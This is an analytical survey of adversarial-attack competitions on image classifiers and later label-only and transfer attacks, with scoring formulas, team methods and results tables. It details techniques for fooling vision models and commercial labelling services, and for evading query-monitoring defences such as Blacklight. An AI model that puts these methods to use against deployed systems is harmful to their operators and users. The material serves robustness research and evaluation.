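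A class's logit is pushed up if its number is positive and down if it is negative. Each restart uses a new list, so it begins near a different part of the decision boundary. On an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model, the average distance between the logits at different starting points rose from 0.38 to 6.41.

On the CIFAR-10 model from the original PGD adversarial training work, ODI lowered robust accuracy from 46.06% to 44.45% with the same number of gradient steps. A tuned version lowered it to 44.00% with 3,000 steps per image, while the best earlier attack needed 180,000 to reach 44.03%. The gain was much larger on one of the other six defences that Tashiro and colleagues tested, where accuracy fell from 56.5% to 39.5%.

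### First place: biased starts and abandoned images

The winning team, green hand, came from the University of Electronic Science and Technology of China. It started with ODI and PGD and changed the size and number of the attack's steps. Within each restart, the step size fell along a cosine curve from 8/255 to a thousandth of that. The number of steps per restart rose from 10 to 60 over the course of the attack.

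The entry used up to 17 restarts. If their lengths rose evenly, an image that went through all of them would take about 600 steps, six times the permitted average. The team stayed within that average by stopping as soon as an image misled the model and by abandoning images whose loss was still low after several restarts, since these were unlikely to cross the boundary later.

The team also replaced ODI's random directions with biased ones. *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack* (Liu, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) describes how they recorded which random directions had led to adversarial examples on 11 models. For most models, the successful directions lowered the correct class's score and raised the score of the class that the model ended up choosing. For a few, they also raised the correct class's score, which the team suspects is a sign of gradient masking.

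The attack learns the pattern for each model as it goes:

1. In the first restart, use random directions and record those that lead to adversarial examples.
2. Add up the recorded numbers for each class and note whether each sum is positive or negative.
3. In later restarts, draw the correct class's number from between −0.5 and 0.1 if its sum was negative, or between −0.1 and 0.5 if it was positive.
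4. Pick one other class at random and give it 0.8 or −0.8, matching the sign of its sum.
5. Draw the remaining numbers at random, as in ODI.

### Second place: a loss that can't saturate

UM-SIAT, a team from the University of Macau and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, concentrated on the loss. It kept cross-entropy but first divided all the logits by the gap between the correct class and its nearest rival:

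$$L(z, y) = \mathrm{CE}\!\left(\frac{z}{z_y - \max_{i \neq y} z_i},\; y\right)$$

With logits of 300, 100 and 50, the gap is 200 and the rescaled logits are 1.5, 0.5 and 0.25. The correct class's probability is 60%, so the gradient is no longer close to zero. After the division, the top two logits always differ by 1, so the correct class's probability can never exceed 73%, however confident the model is.

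The attack must treat the divisor as a fixed number when it computes the gradient. If it also differentiated the divisor, the gap would stay at 1 however the image changed, and closing the real gap would not raise the loss. This loss uses all the logits, whereas DLR uses only three or four.

The loss came from the team's earlier attack, *LAFEAT* (Yu, Gao and Xu, 2021), which exploits a model's inner layers. It trains a small extra classifier on each layer and uses it to guide the perturbation. The contest's rules barred attacks from using the inner layers, so the team could reuse only the loss and some smaller techniques.

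UM-SIAT also sorted the models automatically. Its program first ran ten steps of the untargeted attack, then a short attack aimed at the three most likely wrong classes. If the targeted phase sharply lowered a model's accuracy, the program classed the model as non-robust and divided the remaining steps among nine target classes. Otherwise, it used all the remaining steps on the untargeted loss.

### Third place: a test with twice the budget

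S3L, from ShanghaiTech University, tried to identify the images it could not attack successfully before putting much effort into them. It first attacked every image for five steps with a larger budget than the rules allowed, such as 2ε, and then shrank the change to fit the real budget. If the image still fooled the model after shrinking, S3L did not attack it further. If even the larger change had failed, the team dropped the image. It attacked the remaining images with ODI and 20-step PGD.

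Every image within ε of the original is also within 2ε, so if no image in the larger region misleads the model, none in the smaller region can. But five failed steps don't prove that the larger region is safe, so this is only a quick estimate. S3L reports a false negative rate of about 0.01%, which suggests that it lost very few images this way.

### Fourth place: starts from real images

BorderLine objected that ODI's random directions may call for combinations of logits that no real picture would produce. It replaced them with the logits of another image t, chosen at random. Two initial steps made the attacked image's logits more similar to those of t, as measured by the cosine of the angle between them:

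$$\frac{f(x) \cdot f(t)}{\|f(x)\|_2 \, \|f(t)\|_2}$$

An 18-step PGD attack followed, with a different target class at each restart. The step size was twice the budget for the first five steps and a quarter of it for the rest. Only the smaller steps used momentum.

The team published its score on the known models as it added each part, which shows where the improvement came from.

| Attack | Score in the first stage |
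|---|---|
| PGD | 46.18 |
| PGD with ODI | 51.76 |
| With changing target classes | 52.09 |
| With momentum | 52.23 |
| With real targets instead of ODI | 52.40 |

ODI accounts for 5.58 of the 6.22 points gained, about 90%, and every entrant could read about it before the contest began. BorderLine's own idea added 0.17 points. With 15 models and 1,000 images each, that is about 26 more successes in 15,000 attempts, so some of this gain may be due to chance.

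### How close the results were

More than 1,600 teams took part and made over 2,500 submissions.

| Place | Team | Second stage | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | green hand | 50.93 | 51.104 |
| 2 | UM-SIAT | 50.65 | 50.961 |
| 3 | S3L | 50.56 | 50.955 |
| 4 | BorderLine | 50.69 | 50.895 |
| 5 | Kanra | 50.65 | 50.888 |
| 6 | BalaBala2020 | 50.55 | 50.887 |

Kanra used many short restarts, with two ODI steps and four attack steps each, and then continued from the images with the highest loss. BalaBala2020 added up the perturbations it had found for some images and tried the sum on others, which required predictions but no gradients.

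First and sixth place were 0.217 points apart, or about 22 images per 10,000. The winner, green hand, beat second place by 14 images per 10,000, twice the gap between second and sixth. It also led in every stage, so it probably had the best attack. The order behind it is much less certain. BorderLine placed second in the second stage but fourth in the final, which used the same models and ten times as many images.

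The differences were larger further down the leaderboard. In *CVPR Competition 6 Summary*, the blogger c0ldstudy describes a first attempt based on the Carlini-Wagner attack, which scored 41.76. The team then combined ODI with Auto-PGD on cross-entropy and finished 38th with 47.11. According to the post, most of the top methods also used ODI and Auto-PGD but tried several loss functions.

S3L noticed early on why the leading scores would be so close. In its PGD tests, about 50% of images were easy to turn into adversarial examples and about 40% were almost impossible. The ranking depended on the remaining 10%, which required many steps. These figures are rough, since the leading scores would have been near 60, not 51, if the attacks had misled the models on the entire 10%. BorderLine's results suggest that the contested share was nearer 6%, roughly the difference between plain PGD and its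 best attack.

### Adaptive Auto Attack

The winners developed their entry into a general test called Adaptive Auto Attack. It starts with 25 steps per restart and adds five each time until it reaches 50. At every restart, it also ranks the images by loss and discards a larger share from the bottom of the ranking. This share rises by ten percentage points at a time to 90%, then more slowly to 97%.

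Liu and colleagues compared it with AutoAttack on nearly 50 models. On average, it used 10.4 times fewer predictions and 5.4 times fewer gradients, and the robust accuracy it measured was about 0.1 percentage points lower. On a TRADES model, for example, it measured 53.01% robust accuracy and AutoAttack measured 53.08%, a difference of seven images in 10,000. It computed 1.78 million gradients instead of 10.4 million, but that is still 178 per image, well over the contest's limit.

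The saving was smaller on ImageNet models, where AutoAttack needed a little under three times as many gradients as the new attack. On the model trained with feature scattering, AutoAttack needed only 1.5 times as many, because far more images remained under attack for longer.

The biased starting directions also matter most for defences of this kind. On one model with suspected gradient masking, robust accuracy was 42.5% with ODI's random directions, 40.0% with the learned ones and 55.5% with the learned ones reversed. On the more robust models, the learned directions lowered accuracy by only 0.1 to 0.2 points compared with random ones. The method mainly saves time when testing a sound defence, but a bad starting direction can hide much of the weakness of a defence that masks its gradients.

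Time is still a constraint. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) describes AutoAttack as the standard tool of RobustBench, the reference benchmark for robust models. But *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) uses a reduced version, with 40 steps instead of 100 because of limited computing resources. It also omits FAB, which was much less effective than the other attacks on the models tested. These changes make models look about half a point more robust than on RobustBench, which is more than twice the gap between first and sixth place in the contest.

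### Efficiency near a floor

The contest measured how quickly an attack could approach a limit that slower attacks had already found. For example, AutoAttack reduced accuracy to 44.04% on the CIFAR-10 model that Tashiro and colleagues used to test ODI. Tuned ODI and the earlier 180,000-step attack each came within about four images in 10,000 of that result, although the three attacks differ greatly in method and computation.

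The leading teams evidently found no major weakness that their rivals missed. If one team had lowered a single model's accuracy by four points more than the others did and matched them on the other 14 models, its score would have risen by 0.27 points, more than the gap between first and sixth. Discovering a 40-point drop like the one Croce and Hein found for bilateral adversarial training would have put a team far ahead.

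The rules made such discoveries unlikely. Researchers had usually broken a defence by studying how it worked and building an attack for it, as Athalye and colleagues did with random resizing. In this contest, entrants couldn't see the models that decided the ranking, and the organisers wanted attacks that worked on all of them.

The floor is also not a proven limit. S3L points out that mathematical verification can establish that no adversarial example exists within the budget, but the rules gave entrants only logits and gradients. The 40% of images that seemed almost impossible to attack are therefore known only to resist gradient attacks, and some may still have undiscovered adversarial examples.

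## The CVPR 2021 contest without a limit on pixel changes

The second contest at the CVPR workshop let entrants change an ImageNet photograph as much as they liked, as long as people still saw the same object in it. The organisers argue in *Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet Competition* that real attackers have no reason to keep their changes small. For example, the seller of a banned product needs customers to recognise it in a picture, but the picture doesn't have to match an original that nobody else has seen.

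*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) had already proposed a contest without a limit on pixel changes. Attackers could submit any picture that clearly showed either a bird or a bicycle. An attack would succeed if every human judge agreed on which one it showed and the model confidently chose the other. The 2021 contest was narrower, because attackers had to start from a given photograph and the score also depended on how the result looked.

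### Three stages and unknown models

The organisers took 15 photographs from each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, choosing only ones that the target models labelled correctly, and used 5,000 in each of three stages. In the first stage, entrants altered the images on their own computers and uploaded them. The targets were EfficientNet-B5, ResNeXt-101 and Inception v4. The second stage lasted seven days and used new images and three larger targets, EfficientNet-L2, ViT-Large and ResNeSt-269. As a simple defence, all six targets padded and blurred each image before classifying it. Entrants had no access to the targets, so they had to rely on transfer.

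The ten best teams of the second stage reached the final, and experts picked ten more from the teams ranked below them. This allowed teams with unusual attacks but mediocre automated scores to reach the final. Finalists submitted their programs, which the organisers ran on the last 5,000 images.

### The machine score

The first two stages used an automatic score:

$$S = 100 \times \text{success rate} \times \sqrt{1 - \frac{\min(\text{FID},\, 200)}{200}} \times \sqrt{1 - 2\,\big(\text{clip}(\text{LPIPS}) - 0.2\big)}$$

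Here clip raises any value below 0.2 to 0.2 and lowers any value above 0.7 to 0.7.

FID, the Fréchet Inception Distance, is a common measure of how realistic a set of generated images is. It passes the clean and the altered images through an Inception network and compares the statistics of the resulting features. With μ for the mean of the features and Σ for their covariance, *DASH* (2025) gives it as

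$$\text{FID} = \|\mu_1 - \mu_2\|_2^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\Big(\Sigma_1 + \Sigma_2 - 2(\Sigma_1 \Sigma_2)^{1/2}\Big)$$

For a single feature, the FID is (μ₁ − μ₂)² + (σ₁ − σ₂)², where μ is the mean and σ is the standard deviation. If the clean images have a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2, and the altered ones have 6 and 4, the FID is 1 + 4 = 5.

FID compares two sets of images and doesn't check that each altered image resembles its own original. An entrant could have replaced every photograph with an unrelated one that models are known to get wrong. To prevent this, the organisers added LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity), which compares each image with its original inside a network called VGG:

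$$\text{LPIPS} = \sum_{l} \frac{1}{H_l W_l} \sum_{h,w} \big\| f^{\,l}_{hw} - \hat f^{\,l}_{hw} \big\|_2$$

For each layer l, it takes the distance between the original image's features, f, and the altered image's features, f̂, at each of the layer's H × W positions, and averages these distances. The full version, given in *GreedyPixel* (2025), also has weights fitted to human judgments, which the contest's formula leaves out.

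Suppose an attack has a success rate of 0.8, an FID of 20 and an LPIPS of 0.30. The FID term is √0.9 ≈ 0.949 and the LPIPS term is √0.8 ≈ 0.894, so the score is 100 × 0.8 × 0.949 × 0.894 ≈ 67.9.

The LPIPS term lowers the score only when the distance exceeds 0.2. *Property-Preserving Hashing for $\ell_1$-Distance Predicates* (2025) gives a rule of thumb that two images look similar below 0.2 and clearly different above 0.3. On another set of images, *RAID* (2025) reports average distances of 0.09, 0.24 and 0.40 for attacks with L-infinity budgets of 8, 16 and 32. These would give LPIPS terms of 1, 0.96 and 0.77. An ordinary bounded attack with a budget of 8 would therefore lose nothing on this term, while doubling the budget from 16 to 32 would make up for the lower term only if it raised the success rate by about a quarter.

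### The human score

In the final, people judged every image that fooled the model. Five annotators compared it with the original and voted on whether its meaning had changed. Five also rated its quality from 1 to 5, and the organisers averaged their marks. The final score was

$$S_{\text{final}} = \sum_{\text{successful images}} S_s \times \frac{S_q}{5}$$

where S_s is 1 if the image kept its meaning and 0 if it didn't, and S_q is the average quality mark. The maximum was 5,000.

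The official description of the quality scale contradicts this formula. Level 1 is the best, for an image almost identical to the original, and level 5 is the worst, for one people can barely recognise. If both were applied as written, the lowest-quality images would have earned the most points.

The description almost certainly has the scale backwards. The winners, Liu, Zhang and Zhang (2022), treat a higher mark as better in *Towards Transferable Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Minimum Changes*. The results also fit this reading. A team that limited its changes to 16 averaged 2.30, while one that allowed 32 averaged 1.90, and larger changes are unlikely to have made the images look better.

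### The results

The organisers evaluated 3,007 submissions from around a hundred teams. Liu and his co-authors report 1,559 teams, probably because they count everyone who registered.

| Place | Team | Stage 1 success | Stage 1 score | Stage 2 success | Stage 2 score | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | AdvRandom | 86.96% | 81.98 | 82.76% | 74.93 | 2,210 |
| 2 | GoodAdv | 46.08% | 42.40 | 76.04% | 57.32 | 2,114 |
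| 3 | DemiguiseWoo | 92.78% | 84.69 | 76.60% | 63.31 | 1,861 |
| 4 | Advers | 95.14% | 87.80 | 80.00% | 66.27 | 1,816 |
| 5 | fangzheng00 | 78.26% | 71.17 | 80.00% | 56.37 | 1,805 |

GoodAdv came second even though its first-stage success rate was by far the lowest of the five. The visual quality of its images, which the organisers credit for this result, is only part of the explanation. Dividing a team's final score by 1,000 times its success rate gives the average mark per successful image, counting images whose meaning changed as zero. The teams published enough figures to calculate the following for four of the five.

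| Team | Largest change to a pixel value | Final success | Average mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvRandom | 4 to 64, chosen for each image | 77.5% | 2.85 |
| GoodAdv | No limit | At least 92% | 2.1 to 2.3 |
| Advers | 32 | 95.5% | 1.90 |
| fangzheng00 | 16 | 78.4% | 2.30 |

GoodAdv's row is inferred from AdvRandom, which reports that the runner-up's average mark was 2.3. Whether "runner-up" means the second-placed team or the second-highest mark, GoodAdv can't have averaged more than that, so it needed a success rate of about 92% or more to reach 2,114 points. By the final, GoodAdv fooled the model very often, and its images looked somewhat better than those of Advers, which had a similar success rate.

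AdvRandom won with the lowest final success rate in the table. Its lead came entirely from the quality marks.

### AdvRandom: the smallest budget that works

AdvRandom consisted of Fangcheng Liu and Chao Zhang of Peking University and Hongyang Zhang of the University of Waterloo, who had also led the work on TRADES. They used a standard transfer attack that combined momentum, input diversity and gradient smoothing, and added a way to choose the budget separately for each image:

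1. Split the available networks into eight surrogates and eight validation networks.
2. Attack the surrogates with an L-infinity budget of 4.
3. Run the validation networks on the result. If together they give the correct class a probability below 1%, stop and submit the image.
4. Otherwise, continue from the current image with the next budget: 6, 8, 12, 16, 32 and finally 64.

For example, if the probability of the correct class is 60% with a budget of 4, 20% with 6, 4% with 8 and 0.5% with 12, the attack stops at 12.

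The attack usually fools the surrogates with the smallest budget, so their outputs can't be used to decide when to stop. Testing on networks not used in the attack is like testing a trained model on data it hasn't seen. The 1% threshold adds a safety margin, since a network can mislabel an image while still giving the correct class a probability of 30%.

Choosing the budget for each image suits the scoring, as an invented example shows. One image fools the target with a budget of 4 and another needs 32, and annotators would give 5 marks for a change of size 4 and 2 marks for a change of size 32. A fixed budget of 4 earns 5 marks, because the second image doesn't fool the target. A fixed budget of 32 fools the target both times but earns only 2 + 2 = 4. Choosing the budget for each image earns 5 + 2 = 7.

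Liu and colleagues later measured the gain on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, with Inception ResNet v2 as the target. The standard attack, with a fixed budget of about 8.7, succeeded 63.9% of the time. Choosing a budget for each image raised the success rate to 69.4% and lowered the typical budget (the harmonic mean over successful images) to about 7.4. They compared both versions at the settings that maximised a score that gives each success 1/budget, which is close to what their method is designed to improve. They also tuned the threshold using results on the target. Still, the method beat fixed budgets in all three splits between surrogate and validation networks that they compared in detail.

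The split matters because the attack stops too early if the validation networks are too similar to the surrogates. Liu and colleagues therefore looked for two groups of networks between which attacks transfer poorly. They also wanted poor transfer within each group, so that each would cover a wide range of networks. Across their experiments, final scores tended to be higher when transfer was lower, with an average correlation of about −0.82 between their measure of transfer and the score.

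### GoodAdv: changing the strength of an image's own patterns

GoodAdv came from Tsinghua University, which co-organised the contest. Its attack had no pixel limit and didn't add a perturbation in the usual sense. It used the Fourier transform, which rewrites an image as a sum of waves, from low frequencies (broad areas of light and dark) to high ones (fine texture). The attack multiplies the strength of each wave by a number and turns the result back into an image:

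$$x' = \mathcal{F}^{-1}\big(W \odot \mathcal{F}(x)\big)$$

𝓕 is the Fourier transform, W is the grid of multipliers and ⊙ multiplies the two grids entry by entry. If every multiplier is 1, the image stays the same.

A row of four pixels with values 100, 104, 100 and 104 is the sum of a constant 102 and a wave that alternates between −2 and +2. Multiplying the wave by 3 changes the row to 96, 108, 96 and 108, while multiplying it by 0 changes every pixel to 102.

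The attack adjusts the multipliers step by step, using the gradient of a classifier's loss with respect to them. It takes larger steps for high frequencies, because people are less sensitive to changes in fine detail. It uses the same multipliers for red, green and blue, which limits visible shifts in colour.

This choice had a drawback because the targets blurred every image, which weakens the fine detail that some 2018 entrants had deliberately avoided. The blurring may explain GoodAdv's poor result in the first stage. It probably recovered by making stronger changes. The product of its FID and LPIPS terms, found by dividing its machine score by its success rate, fell from 0.92 in the first stage to 0.75 in the second, while its success rate rose from 46% to 76%.

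### The other finalists

DemiguiseWoo, in third place, used an attack whose loss combined LPIPS, one of the terms in the machine score, with the mean squared change to the pixels. The team also tried FID but found it less suitable. The attack took 45 steps of 0.36 and five of 0.072, so it couldn't change any pixel value by more than about 16.6, even though the team describes its perturbations as unrestricted.

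Advers limited its pixel changes to 32. Random resizing makes an attack's gradients noisy, so at every step the team averaged the gradients from nine randomly transformed copies of the image. It did not use momentum because momentum made the changes easier to see. The fifth-placed team, fangzheng00, set a limit of 16 and added random rotations of up to 30 degrees to the usual resizing and padding. Four of its eight surrogate models were adversarially trained.

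The sixth-placed team, green hand, shared its name with the winner of the white-box contest. According to qilong-zhang's code page, *CVPR2021 Competition Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet*, the team also used a transfer attack. In a simple test, replacing the usual sign step with one that moves pixel values further where the gradient is larger raised its score from about 8 to about 22 out of 100.

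### Why bounded attacks won

So although the contest was meant to go beyond small bounded changes, four of the top five entries were transfer attacks with bounded changes. *SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025), a study of how people see unrestricted attacks, points out that the winning entry was really a restricted attack that chose its limit for each image.

The scoring encouraged this. Advers tried many methods in the first stage and settled on L-infinity perturbations because they got a higher machine score. The human score also favored small changes, since annotators saw the original next to the altered image and gave the best mark when the two were nearly identical. An attack that repaints a red car blue may produce a natural image that everyone would still call a car, but the image no longer matches the original. Under the rule Brown and colleagues had proposed, such a change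 would count in full.

If the final had dropped the quality marks and counted only successful images that kept their meaning, Advers would probably have beaten AdvRandom, 95.5% to 77.5%, unless its larger changes made many objects unrecognisable.

The scoring wasn't the only cause. Existing unrestricted attacks also transferred badly. In tests by Liu and colleagues, one that changes colours fooled an unseen network only 9.1% of the time, and one that changes an image's style only 12.4%. The targets also favoured bounded attacks, because they were ordinary high-accuracy networks, which small changes can fool. In the winners' later tests against an adversarially trained network, their bounded attack lowered accuracy only from 66.9% to 64.7%. A new unrestricted attack, which applied the same budget selection to changes in style, lowered it to 28.5%. A contest with adversarially trained targets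 would have given entrants a much better reason to develop such attacks.

### Human judges or formulas

The organisers had good reason to let people decide the final. Fazlija and colleagues asked 346 people to rate real photographs and images from six unrestricted attacks, on a scale from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real). The attack that people found most obvious, which recolours parts of the image, averaged −1.69. Yet it did best of the six on a distance that works like FID but takes its features from a newer network. The researchers also tested 15 measures, including LPIPS, that compare an altered image with its original. Even the most consistent of these rarely had a correlation above 0.3 with the human ratings.

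The contest's own results contain a similar disagreement. In the second stage, the product of the FID and LPIPS terms was 0.83 for Advers, 0.75 for GoodAdv and 0.70 for fangzheng00, but human judges gave Advers the lowest marks of the three in the final. This comparison is loose because the final used different images and the teams may have changed their attacks between the stages.

Formulas can also be manipulated. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) notes that LPIPS is vulnerable to adversarial perturbations, which is unsurprising for a measure built on a neural network. *Pareto-Improving Adversarial Attacks with Primal-Dual Regularization* (2026) notes that FID depends on the number of images when the set is small, and recommends reporting several measures. *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model*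 (2026) reports nine per-image measures besides FID.

Human judging is expensive, however, so it was practical for the final but not for all 3,007 submissions. Each successful image needed ten judgments, five on meaning and five on quality, or nearly 48,000 for Advers alone. Fazlija and colleagues put the cost of one of their studies, with 5,000 ratings, at about £215. At that price per rating, judging Advers would have cost about £2,000, and judging twenty finalists with as many successful images would have cost about £40,000.

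A language model that can process images might be a cheaper first filter. In the same research, OpenAI's GPT-4o could rate almost 3,000 images for about $5. It rated roughly 90% of images from the three colour attacks negatively, but only 29% from the attack that people also found hardest to spot, though newer models may do better.

The subjectivity of the marks probably had little effect on the top places. Individual ratings of altered images in Fazlija's study had a standard deviation of about 1.2. If the contest's marks varied as much and were independent, averaging over five people and some 4,000 images would leave an error of about 7 points in a team's total. The 96-point gap between first and second place is far larger than that, but the 11-point gap between fourth and fifth could be due to chance.

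This estimate doesn't cover shared bias, such as stricter annotators judging one team's images. The organisers published no figures on how closely annotators agreed, and they don't mention including unaltered images as a check. People also distrust genuine photographs: in Fazlija's study, real ImageNet pictures averaged only about 0.9 out of 2. Without a comparable figure for the contest, it is hard to tell how much of the gap between AdvRandom's 2.85 and a perfect 5 came from visible changes and how much from cautious marking.

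## Later use of the contests' attack methods, 2019 to 2026

Researchers still base new attacks on the transfer techniques from the 2017 and 2018 contests. The label-only searches from the Adversarial Vision Challenge had less influence, partly because a more efficient search appeared within five months of the contest's end.

### HopSkipJump: estimating a gradient from labels

The Boundary Attack tries a random move and discards it if the model returns the correct label. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, saw this as a waste, because a failed move also shows where the decision boundary is. Their attack uses both kinds of answer. It starts from a mislabelled image and repeats these steps:

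1. Search by halving between the mislabelled image and the photograph until the image is almost on the boundary.
2. Add a tiny change in each of B random directions u and send the results to the model. Record φ = 1 for a wrong label and φ = −1 for the correct one.
3. Combine the answers into an estimate of the direction that leads away from the correct label.
4. In round t, move in that direction by the current distance to the photograph divided by √t. Halve the step until the label is wrong.

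The estimate in step 3 is

$$\hat{g} = \frac{1}{B-1} \sum_{b=1}^{B} \big(\phi_b - \bar{\phi}\big)\, u_b$$

where φ̄ is the average answer. Subtracting it makes the estimate less noisy when the image is slightly off the boundary and one answer is more common than the other.

Suppose an image had only two pixel values and the model mislabelled everything to the right of a vertical boundary. Moves of (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6) give wrong labels, while (−0.6, 0.8) and (−1, 0) give correct ones. Adding the first two moves and subtracting the last two gives (3, −0.6), which points roughly to the right.

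Real images have many more dimensions, so the estimate is much rougher. If the boundary is flat, 100 random directions on a Tiny ImageNet image give an estimate whose cosine with the true direction is about 0.07, roughly eight times that of a single random direction.

The attack uses 100 directions in the first round and 100√t in round t. Each search in step 1 takes about 20 more queries, so the 1,000 queries allowed in 2018 would be enough for about five rounds. The table converts Chen and colleagues' median L2 distances on an undefended ImageNet ResNet-50 into a typical change per pixel value, on the 0 to 255 scale.

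| Attack | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack, untargeted | 24.2 | 21.0 | 1.8 |
| HopSkipJump, untargeted | 6.4 | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| Boundary Attack, targeted | 57.5 | 54.5 | 26.9 |
| HopSkipJump, targeted | 47.3 | 25.5 | 7.2 |

HopSkipJump is far better in the untargeted case, but its targeted changes are still very large after 1,000 queries. On the same scale, the best untargeted score on the 2018 leaderboard was about 3.7, and ttbrunner's second-placed targeted attack scored about 22. Both scores beat HopSkipJump's at 1,000 queries, even though the contest's leading models were defended. The comparison is rough because the contest's smaller images have fewer dimensions to search, but it suggests that with so few queries, a good surrogate model helped more than a better search method.

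Chen and colleagues drew little from the contest in developing HopSkipJump. They started from the Boundary Attack, which is older than the contest. They discuss ttbrunner's method but chose not to rely on a surrogate model, which helps only if attacks transfer from it to the target.

### Label-only attacks in 2025 and 2026

Later attacks need far fewer queries. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared their attack with several others, including HopSkipJump, RayS and ADBA, in *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*. RayS and ADBA search by flipping signs, considering only changes that move every pixel value by the same amount, up or down. RayS starts by moving all values up, then reverses the direction for half of the image, then for quarters and so on, and keeps a reversal if it brings the boundary closer. ADBA compares two reversals at a time, so it doesn't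 need to measure each distance to the boundary exactly.

The new attack is called DPAttack, the same name as an unrelated 2020 attack on detectors. It chooses its starting direction from the photograph's mix of coarse and fine patterns, without queries. The median distance to the boundary along this direction was about 18 on the 0 to 255 scale, compared with 87 for random noise. The attack then reverses whole runs of neighbouring pixels that share a sign. The table gives untargeted success rates against an ordinary ResNet-50 on 200 ImageNet photographs, with an L-infinity budget of about 13.

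| Attack | 50 queries | 100 queries | 500 queries | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | 6.0% | 15.0% | 20.5% | 20.5% | 21.0% |
| RayS | 16.5% | 25.0% | 70.5% | 89.5% | 100% |
| ADBA | 22.5% | 49.5% | 87.5% | 93.5% | 100% |
| DPAttack (2026) | 55.0% | 66.0% | 92.0% | 97.5% | 100% |

The success rates in the HopSkipJump row look too low. In its inventors' tests, also on an ImageNet ResNet-50, the L-infinity version reached a median change of about 4 after 5,000 queries, so it should succeed on well over half of the images when the limit is 13. Liu and colleagues may have used a different version or different settings. The gaps between the three sign-flipping attacks are more believable. They are small at 1,000 queries, and DPAttack's advantage is mostly below 200 queries.

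Adversarial training still makes attacks much less likely to succeed. With 1,000 queries against an adversarially trained ImageNet network, the better of DPAttack's two versions succeeded 50.5% of the time and RayS 44.5%.

Liu and colleagues also attacked image-labelling services from Google, Baidu, Tencent and Imagga. With the same budget, one version of DPAttack succeeded on 75% of images at Tencent, 90% at Baidu and 100% at Google and Imagga, with a median of 21 to 23 queries. In 2018 ttbrunner needed 346 queries to make Google's service give one picture a specific wrong label, which is harder than causing any wrong label. These attacks all query the service, so their results don't measure transfer.

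Later attacks also use the 2018 idea of combining surrogates with queries. *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors* (2025) adds directions from surrogates to a gradient estimate based on labels. *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (2025) offers a similar option and lists ttbrunner's method among the early label-only attacks. *Accelerating Targeted Hard-Label Adversarial Attacks in Low-Query Black-Box Settings* (2025) covers targeted attacks with fewer than 1,000 queries, the contest's limit. It uses the edges in an image, not a surrogate, to approach the photograph quickly. The contest deserves some credit for the combined approach, but the largest savings in queries came from other work.

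### Defences that monitor or disturb queries

The Adversarial Vision Challenge banned models that store earlier queries, but researchers elsewhere built such defences to detect label-only attacks, which send nearly identical images. Chen, Carlini and Wagner proposed an early detector that compares each image with earlier ones from the same account, but an attacker can get around it by opening more accounts. *Blacklight* (2020) therefore describes a system that computes a set of short fingerprints for each image and looks for matches in one table for all users. Nearly identical images share many fingerprints, so the system can find them without comparing whole images.

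Blacklight works well against attacks that aren't designed to evade it. According to *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023), it reduced the success of leading attacks to as low as 0%. In Liu and colleagues' test with 100 queries per image, it detected HopSkipJump, RayS and ADBA every time, typically within the first ten queries, but it did not detect a modified DPAttack. *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (2023) had already concluded that defenses of this kind were not yet secure.

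Detectors that look for similar images also raise false alarms. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) gives the example of stills from a security camera, which are nearly identical even when there is no attack. Another detector in its survey ignores similarity and flags accounts that send many images whose two most probable labels are almost tied. Label-only attacks constantly produce such images because they work along the decision boundary. Neither kind of detector can do much about a transfer attack that sends only one finished image.

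The contest had also excluded randomized models. *Closing the Gap* (Zimmer, Andreina and colleagues, 2023) tested such models on CIFAR-10 against *PopSkipJump* (2021), a version of HopSkipJump for randomized classifiers. Strong random noise raised robust accuracy by almost 13 points but lowered clean accuracy by almost 30.

The proposed defence adds noise only when the model is unsure. Two classes are tied at the decision boundary, so neither can have a probability above one half, whereas the model labels most genuine photographs confidently. This rule raised robust accuracy against PopSkipJump by up to 9 points on CIFAR-10 and 20 on CIFAR-100, and lowered clean accuracy by at most 2. The contest's blanket ban on randomness may therefore have excluded some useful defences.

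### Transfer attacks under equal conditions

Papers that introduce new transfer attacks usually report that they beat older ones, but the tests differ from paper to paper. *BlackboxBench* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2023) reran 30 transfer attacks and 29 query attacks in shared code. It found that adversarial examples transfer better between models trained in the same way, which fits the experience of 2018.

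*Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) reviewed more than a hundred transfer attacks and tested them with a budget of 16/255. Untargeted attacks took ten steps, usually with a single ResNet-50 as the surrogate. The table gives misclassification rates for the contest techniques and three newer attacks. The first column is the average rate across four vision transformers, which differ greatly from the surrogate. DiffPure is a defence that cleans images with a diffusion model, a kind of image generator.

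| Attack | Four transformers | Guided denoiser | DiffPure | Adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative steps | 12.3% | 5.9% | 8.7% | 39.7% |
| Momentum | 22.8% | 17.9% | 13.3% | 40.6% |
| Momentum, smoothed gradient | 18.5% | 25.4% | 32.3% | 41.7% |
| Momentum, input diversity | 40.5% | 42.0% | 19.9% | 41.4% |
| Momentum, four surrogates | 54.4% | 63.0% | 20.6% | 43.4% |
| LTP (trained attack network) | 78.9% | 97.3% | 26.0% | 41.1% |
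| MEF | 81.6% | 86.7% | 44.3% | 47.6% |
| OPS | 94.8% | 98.1% | 88.9% | 60.9% |

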